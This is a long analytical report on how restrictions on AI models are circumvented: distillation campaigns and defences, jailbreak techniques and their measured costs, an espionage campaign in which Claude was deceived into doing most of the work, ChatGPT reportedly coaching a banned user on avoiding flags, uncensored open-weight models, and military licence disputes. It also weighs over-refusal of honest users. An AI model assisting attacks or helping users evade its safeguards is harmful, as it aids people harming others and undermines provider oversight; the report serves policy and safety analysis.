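Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026, before the accusation against Alibaba. It describes industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the government promised to promote information sharing, help developers detect extraction, and work with them on ways to hold offenders to account. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, argues that the memo needs specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the advanced chips that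 distillers use.

Congress has considered a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it the day before the memo. The sanctions could include being put on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

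In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) says that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the list over distillation. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would give American developers more time to make their models safe.

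American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lack evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. A short interval does limit how much a developer can copy from a rival's newest model, but the developer can spend months collecting answers from older models.

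The charge of a double standard has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so nobody needed a false account to use it. PC Gamer notes that Anthropic itself trained Claude on copyrighted works. A court ruled this fair use, but the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over claims that it had pirated books. Authors may reasonably have little sympathy for its complaint, but that doesn't affect whether the accusation is true.

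### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the boldest claim. In their advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they name six firms and call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the size of a campaign doesn't show how much a company gained from it.

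The number of exchanges alone is a poor guide to how much a rival can copy. If each exchange yields 2,000 tokens of usable text, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure amount to 300 million tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to about 300 billion. DeepSeek's total would be a tiny share of the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model, but a small set of carefully chosen examples can noticeably change what a model does when developers use it late in training. Anthropic also counted only the traffic it detected on its own service.

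The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But the data may have been cheap. Exame cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable, so 300 million tokens would cost $15,000. If distillation saved DeepSeek a lot of money, the saving was mainly in research that Anthropic and others had already paid for.

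Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It dates R1, DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, to early 2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. These details don't show that the campaigns didn't happen, but they are reasons to be careful about using the lists as evidence of what went into a particular model.

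Anthropic can see the questions and Claude's answers, but not which answers a laboratory kept, what else it trained on, or how good its model would have been without Claude's answers. Some of the traffic may not have been used for training. The agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude's programming tool for its ordinary software work, and Exame reports that Alibaba used Claude for AI research. Resellers mix distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so the counts depend on how well Anthropic separated the two.

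Anthropic also has reasons to make the contribution look large. It supports export controls on chips, and rapid Chinese progress seems to show that they have failed. The controls look more successful if that progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, as Anthropic says. Sanctions would also hurt its competitors. In his memo, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios made the narrower claim that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on *select* benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

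No independent researcher seems to have measured how much distillation contributed to the accused laboratories' models. Doing so would require a laboratory's training data, or two versions of its model, one trained with the distilled answers and one without. Academic experiments show that distillation can pass on skills, but most of them used small models and mathematics problems. Distillation probably gave the accused laboratories real help with reasoning and coding, the skills they sampled most, but the public evidence doesn't support calling it the main cause of their progress.

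### What the defences cost honest customers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that older models with weaker protections can no longer read transcripts from newer ones, and that with Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made a request can use the transcript. Two filters screen for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic also links suspicious accounts and has banned tens of thousands of them, some within two hours of a campaign's start.

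*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* stresses that whether such a defence works depends on how many requests the distiller can afford. A distiller who gets a tenth as much from each request can send ten times as many, though that costs more and attracts attention. He can also train on what remains visible. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this may be enough, at least for small models in mathematics. Anthropic's figure is its own measurement of the reasoning taken from its own service, and Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will last.

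Honest customers bear some of the burden. Several developers had to rewrite software that used Claude, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer gets no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. It puts the filters' false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports. But if one request in 1,000 came from a distiller and the filters caught every one, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would mean that about half of the blocked requests came from honest customers. Refunding customers who can show that a request was innocent would remove some of the unfairness.

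Students, start-ups and security researchers also face more checks, because distillers most often exploited the accounts meant for these groups. Anthropic loses revenue too, as it says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, this could do more harm than a refusal, because an honest customer may rely on the altered answer instead of looking elsewhere. Researchers are looking for changes that harm a model trained on the answers (the student) more than they harm the reader. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style of the model being copied (the teacher), then measures the accuracy of the teacher and four student models on mathematics problems. Developers can also watermark the answers, which may help them prove copying later but doesn't prevent it.

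None of this stops a laboratory from buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have been doing so. The original customer may have had a legitimate account and a real question, so the provider would have had no reason to block the request.

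## How well do refusals, account bans and age limits hold against determined users?

The Chinese laboratories accused of copying Claude mostly made requests that it did not refuse. Other users want something the model should refuse, have lost their account, or are too young for the service. They can try again as often as they like, usually for free, while the provider has to make decisions about millions of people it doesn't know.

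### How users get past a refusal

Safeguards usually rely only on the conversation, so users get round them by lying about who they are or why they want something, splitting a forbidden task into parts that look harmless, or copying an input that worked for somebody else. Copying takes no skill, so if one inventive person posts a jailbreak online, thousands of others can use it until the developer blocks it.

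*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report that Anthropic published in November 2025, describes attacks by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a few of them. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing clients' defences, and they gave Claude the work in small pieces that looked routine. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in only for a few decisions.

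Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it found and warned the victims. Security researchers complained that it published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its story. It is still plausible that the attackers deceived Claude by posing as security testers, because real testers would make the same claim and ask for much the same work, and Claude had no way to tell them apart. The approval programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI set up for security work in 2026 address this by first checking who the testers are.

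Sometimes a refusal stops only part of a project. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that apparently supported the Chinese government's priorities. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. But the same people used it to add text to pictures for posts claiming that ordinary people were subsidising AI infrastructure. A request to add text to a picture contains little that would trigger a refusal.

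### How much work a jailbreak takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023. It found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, rose from minutes to several hours. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold. The comparison concerns biological misuse, which developers have tried especially hard to prevent, so safeguards against fraud or harassment may not have improved as much.

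Expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone with such a tool needs less expertise but probably many attempts, so a provider that checks an account's whole history, not just each request, has a better chance of noticing the attempts before one succeeds.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated the cost of such a search in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the group's researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

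| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The zeros are good evidence that two of the models resist known methods. They are much weaker evidence about unpublished methods, and AISI's experts invent new ones. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes as built entirely from defences that other developers already use. Google and xAI could therefore apparently close much of the gap without inventing new defences.

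A determined user will look for the least restricted model that can do the job. If Claude refuses a request, they can try it on Grok for the price of a meal. Anthropic's stronger safeguards therefore matter most for tasks that only the most capable models can do.

Developers probably can't make a model refuse every harmful request however it is worded. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has published a mathematical proof that for any finite set of safeguards, some input will defeat them, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). The proof doesn't show how to find that input or how long the search would take. Vassilev therefore recommends constant testing, quick repairs and preparation for failures, to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

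### Why stronger safeguards refuse more honest requests

Many safeguards include a classifier, a program that scores each request or answer by how dangerous it looks. The system blocks anything that scores above a cut-off chosen by the developer. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about an overdose in the same words, so both get the same score. If the developer lowers the cut-off to stop the poisoner, the nurse gets no answer either.

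A better classifier makes fewer mistakes at any given cut-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. Adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. An early version had refused too many harmless requests, but the improved version increased refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance. If the increase is real, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 380,000 more of them.

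After a refusal, both honest and malicious users will usually reword the question or explain why they need the answer, though the malicious users' explanations are false. A developer that ignores explanations will frustrate honest users, but trusting explanations helps people like the GTG-1002 operators. Developers could avoid this choice by checking the explanations, but few people will prove their occupation, such as nursing, to get one question answered.

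### The ban before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account, and staff had then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They closed the account but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

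OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who came back failed to catch her second account. The company found the account only after the police had named her, and then shared it with them.

OpenAI and the victims' lawyers disagree about how the shooter in a Canadian mass shooting opened a second ChatGPT account after she was banned. OpenAI says she somehow evaded its systems, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The lawyers say she had little to evade, because OpenAI's customer-service advice told people with deactivated accounts how to return. According to the lawsuits, as Futurism reports, they could register again with the same email address after 30 days. The lawyers' statement, quoted by Digital Journal, adds that they could use a different address immediately. One suit therefore describes the ban as a one-off deactivation,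 according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

If the lawyers quote this general advice correctly, a banned user could easily have taken it as permission. OpenAI could reply that it never meant the advice for people it had banned over violence.

The journalist Mark Follman read large parts of her conversations for Mother Jones. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings, which suggest that the refusals failed too. She told ChatGPT about the ban, and it explained why OpenAI had flagged her and how to avoid this in future. ChatGPT still refused some of her requests, but she got past refusals by repeating the requests or slightly changing them. A model's explanation of its safeguards can help an honest user who has been refused by mistake, but if Follman is right,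 this one helped someone OpenAI had already judged too dangerous to keep as a customer.

OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting, but by late September it had not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the account. The detector may have missed her conversations, or it may have flagged them without anyone following up.

A warning to the police might have helped more than a ban. According to new complaints described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's investigators considered her a credible threat in June 2025 and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the public relations team overruled them. These allegations conflict with O'Leary's account of the review.

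Nobody can know what the police would have done if they had been warned. They had once removed guns from the shooter's home, but the guns were later returned, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. They also knew about her history of mental illness. Reports of violent conversations might have persuaded them to act again, or might have added little to what they knew.

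### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible in the months before her letter. Reviewers could now report a user even if the user had not discussed a target, means and time, and mental health experts helped with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of users who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

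Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The stated rule also changed little. OpenAI described its earlier threshold as an "imminent and credible" risk of serious physical harm in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It used almost the same words in a blog post that April, quoted by Michigan Public (2026). The difference must therefore lie in how reviewers apply the rule, which outsiders can't see.

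Official inquiries have so far revealed little about why OpenAI missed the second account. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI challenged that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat logs in the lawsuits, with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should let others check what Follman reported, but they may not explain what OpenAI's detectors did.

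In another case, a banned user apparently got back in without hiding who he was. A woman's lawsuit, described in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. He must have regained access, because she later went to court to have him blocked. Her lawyers said that OpenAI had refused for months to block him and that a judge did so in less than one business day.

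OpenAI could make bans much harder to evade by asking every new user for an identity document. But hundreds of millions of people would then have to give up their anonymity because a few evade bans, and sellers in the Chinese resale trade already supply other people's documents for a few dollars.

### Why not report everyone who looks dangerous?

OpenAI said after the shooting that it avoids reporting too many users because an unexpected police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. Experts quoted by The Straits Times disagreed about how to balance safety and privacy. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, called the decision not to report Van Rootselaar "a missed opportunity", but acknowledged that users' privacy was hard to protect. Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance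 arm of the police.

Dangerous users are rare, which makes them much harder to identify, even with a very accurate detector. In an invented example, a provider has a million users, of whom 100 are dangerous. Its detector correctly flags 95 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 95 dangerous users and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged are dangerous.

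The provider could lower the detector's threshold to catch more dangerous users. Suppose sensitivity then rises to 99 per cent and specificity falls to 98 per cent.

| Setting | Dangerous users flagged | Dangerous users missed | Harmless users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95 | 5 | 9,999 |
| Lower threshold | 99 | 1 | 19,998 |

Changing the threshold finds four more dangerous people but also flags almost 10,000 more harmless ones. On a service with 700 million users and the same proportion of dangerous ones, even the original threshold would flag about seven million harmless people.

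Human reviewers can shorten the list. One full-time reviewer, spending ten minutes on each case, would need about ten months to check the 10,094 people flagged at the original threshold. If the reviewers were as accurate as the detector and had independent evidence, they would pass on about 90 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones. But reviewers mostly read the conversations that triggered the flag, so they will repeat some of the detector's mistakes.

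The provider can match its response to the strength of the evidence behind a flag. Fairly weak evidence is enough to have someone read the account's recent conversations or to show the user a helpline. Sending armed police to a teenager's home needs much stronger evidence, because it can frighten or endanger a harmless person. Closing an account needs evidence somewhere between the two, and the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that a closure achieves little if nobody watches for the person's return.

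### Checking a user's age

Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18, while OpenAI allows people to use ChatGPT from age 13 and gives users under 18 a more restricted version. A provider can ask people their age, estimate it from how they use the service, or require an identity document.

Stating their age takes adults almost no effort, but a child can get past the question by entering a different year of birth. In February 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that more than 80 per cent of children aged 8 to 12 had used social media or messaging services the year before, although most such services set a minimum age of 13. Some of these children had watched videos without an account or used a parent's, so the share who had lied about their age was smaller. Even so, the minimum age had not kept most of them away.

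Age limits may fail even when users admit to being minors. In her December ruling, the judge in California described Van Rootselaar as having identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor, and noted the allegation that ChatGPT still responded to her requests for violent sexualised fantasies.

OpenAI began estimating users' ages on its consumer plans in January 2026. Its system uses the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how they use ChatGPT. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the restricted version. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the system had at one point classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. OpenAI may have improved the system since then, and does not appear to have published how many adults are wrongly classified as minors.

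Estimating age is easier than finding future killers because minors are more common. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are under 18 and the system misses 12 per cent of them. It would treat 12,000 minors as adults and restrict the other 88,000. If it also misjudged 5 per cent of adults, a figure invented for this example, it would restrict 45,000 of them. About two thirds of the people it restricted would be minors, whereas fewer than one in 100 flags were correct in the example about dangerous users. A mistake also does less damage, because a wrongly restricted adult can still use ChatGPT and can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document.

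Document checks are stronger against a child who acts alone, but they fail when the child can use an adult's card or account. The number of children who pass this way is hard to measure, because a child who borrows a parent's card appears in the provider's records as the parent. People also sell accounts that have already passed an age check. The games platform Roblox introduced age checks for chat in January 2026, using facial estimates or identity documents, and Wired soon found age-checked accounts on eBay for as little as $4. Wired also reported that the facial estimates had mistaken children for adults and adults for children.

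Age checks can shut out adults who have no identity document or do not want to show one, and some of them look for a way round the check. After Britain began requiring pornography sites to check ages in July 2025, the VPN company Proton reported that British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400 per cent. Proton could not tell how many of the new customers were children rather than adults protecting their privacy.

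They had some reason to worry. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at one of its contractors might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Discord had collected the photographs to handle appeals about age, so many of those users had probably sent them to prove they were old enough.

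## What is left of a restriction once the model runs on someone else's computer?

The only restrictions left on someone running a downloaded open-weight model are the model's training and its licence. Bans, age checks and blocked requests all depend on the provider's servers, which that person never contacts. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains, neither access rules nor filters can constrain such a user.

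A developer can also lose much of its control over a closed model. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The table compares Claude Gov with ordinary Claude and with a downloaded model. The comparison with ordinary Claude uses the description in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

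| Protection | Ordinary Claude | Claude Gov at the US Department of War | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic's | Anthropic's | The developer's, until somebody alters it |
| Safeguards that watch requests | Detect harmful activity and sometimes block it | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and block nothing | Only those the user installs |
| Rules on use | Anthropic can look for breaches and close accounts | A contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing | A licence |

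### Copies without refusals

Further training can remove a model's refusals. Using 2024 technology, one team removed most of the protections from a large model for under $200. People who do this often publish the modified model, so others don't need to repeat the training.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University searched Hugging Face for models whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people publish models, with 43.1 million recorded downloads between them. These repositories were a small part of the site, which held over two million models. One popular unaltered model had 38.4 million downloads by itself.

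Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80 per cent of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. His preprint gave the altered models' rate as 74.1 per cent, so the wide gap is more certain than the exact rate. Partial answers counted as compliance, and a small model that agrees to help with a crime may still give useless advice.

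10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face and 8,164 copies that other people had repackaged, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 originals a month until late 2025. After a new tool automated the work, the rate rose to about 338 a month.

The two studies used different search terms, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure growth. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

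Repackaging makes these models hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, and 10a Labs argues that changes at those accounts would affect the supply more than action against the many people who make originals. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, but 10a Labs says copies of its 936 files still circulate. Others could probably take over the repackaging, since much of it is automated.

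### What the counts miss

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, explains that bots and automated software tests inflate the totals. But a company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of customers adds only one download, and copies that people share privately aren't counted. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 self-hosted AI services that anyone could reach over the internet. Most of these may well run unaltered models, but the number gives some idea of how much AI use happens outside developers' servers.

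The searches are also error-prone. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which could catch models made for writing fiction. 10a Labs had an AI model sort its results and did not check the sorting against human judgement. Altered models with ordinary names are easy to miss, so *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked for them through their links to known altered models. It identified about 11,000, according to 10a Labs.

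These numbers don't measure harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or for writing malicious software. The rest had both legitimate and harmful uses. Download records don't show why someone wanted a model, and a security tester or crime novelist tired of refusals may want the same one as a fraudster.

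### Can developers make weights that resist alteration?

One approach is to train a model so that later training doesn't easily remove its refusals. Researchers have proposed many such defences, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat them. It has also been difficult to tell which defences work best, because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation. It offers a common test and uses it to try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models.

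*Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies another approach, which is to remove dangerous material from the training data. A model that has never read about a subject has no hidden knowledge to unlock, so an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly than other methods, but it calls the protections for open-weight models immature. Filtering works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but removing examples of fraud wouldn't stop a model that can write persuasive letters from writing fraudulent ones.

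Developers could at least test how their models behave after someone tampers with them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed what the developers of popular open-weight models had published about safety, and found that most reported no such tests. The only leading open-weight model it found with these tests on record was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which staff retrained before release as an attacker might. This is inadequate, given how cheaply outsiders can tamper with these models.

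### Licences and the Chinese army's chatbot

A licence restricts only people who choose to obey it or who fear the consequences of a breach. Developers seem to rely on licence restrictions more than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that licences with rules on acceptable use were becoming more common relative to licences allowing any use.

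In November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) showed how little such rules can do. Six researchers had described a chatbot called ChatBIT in a paper that June. According to the Taipei Times (2024), they came from three institutions, two under the Chinese army's main research body, and had built the chatbot on Meta's Llama 2 to gather and process intelligence. Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy.

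That answer was correct, but the researchers already had the weights and needed nothing more from Meta. The breach became public because they wrote a paper about it, and Meta would probably never have known otherwise. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Meta's policy for Llama 3 also prohibits military uses and remains hard to enforce (RSIS, 2025). In Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep Chinese researchers away from American advances, because the two countries' scientists work together so much.

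A licence, like a country block, probably works better against a large business. Such a business may also want the developer's next model, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

### The Department of War asks Anthropic to lift its limits

The US Department of War demanded new terms from Anthropic instead of secretly breaking its existing agreement. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The existing terms already allowed much that ordinary customers may not do, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

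Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Officials objected to a supplier having a veto over military decisions. This is a reasonable worry in general, since an army can't stop mid-operation to negotiate with a software company. But Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch it off, so the supposed veto depended on the department keeping its own promise.

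A customer can escape a supplier's restrictions more easily when a rival is ready to take the contract. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the department, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

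Two courts have since disagreed about the punishment, partly because they applied different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The law in her case defined a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found no sign of that. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind that designation covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

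The decision therefore depended on training, the one protection that stays in a model after delivery. The majority thought it was reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could use this reading against any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. She seems right about the incentive, since a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to leave such limits out.

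Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

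### How long a closed model's limits can matter

Once an open-weight model can do the same job, a refusal by a closed model stops only people who don't know about the alternative or can't run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at less than a year and shrinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it at "only several months". Both rely on evidence from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may differ for the newest models.

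Suppose a developer builds a model that finds software flaws and, in April, gives access only to approved defenders. If an open-weight model matches it in December, the restriction has given defenders eight months to repair what they can. After that, even perfect identity checks and safeguards on the closed model would add little protection against a capable attacker.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is wider for someone with a laptop. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of the models in its collection had between three and eight billion weights, a size that suits home computers. The best open-weight models are much larger, and people may have to rent specialised machines to use them. Renting costs money and creates records, so a restriction on a closed model may delay an amateur for longer than a well-funded group. General tests may also misjudge the gap for a particular skill,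 such as designing a virus, especially if open-weight developers have filtered their training data.

### Why release weights at all?

Open release lets many people use and study a technology that a few companies would otherwise control. The Singapore Consensus lists decentralised power and safety research among the benefits, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds innovation. Researchers need a model's weights to test whether it resists tampering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that closed developers often adopt techniques that began in open models. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. A programmer in a country that Anthropic blocks can use an open model without trusting an anonymous reseller.

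Supporters of open release also argue that critics should count only the danger a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* calls this the marginal risk, meaning what someone could do with the new model beyond what they could already do with search engines, closed models and earlier downloads. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another one protects almost nobody and still leaves honest users somewhat worse off. This is a sound way to judge a single release if the developer compares the models after removing their refusals, as an attacker would.

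Judging a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available works less well for a series of releases. Suppose each new model makes an attack 5 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the attack is about 63 per cent more likely to succeed than at the start. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival, would reveal the increase, though by then nobody could withdraw the earlier models.

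## Why do employees break their employer's rules on AI?

Most people who use AI at work against or outside their employer's rules are trying to get their work done, and some don't know that a rule exists. This unsanctioned use is often called "shadow AI". Employers restrict AI mainly to protect their own information, because a question sent to an AI provider may contain a customer's details or a trade secret.

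### What employers forbid, and how staff get round it

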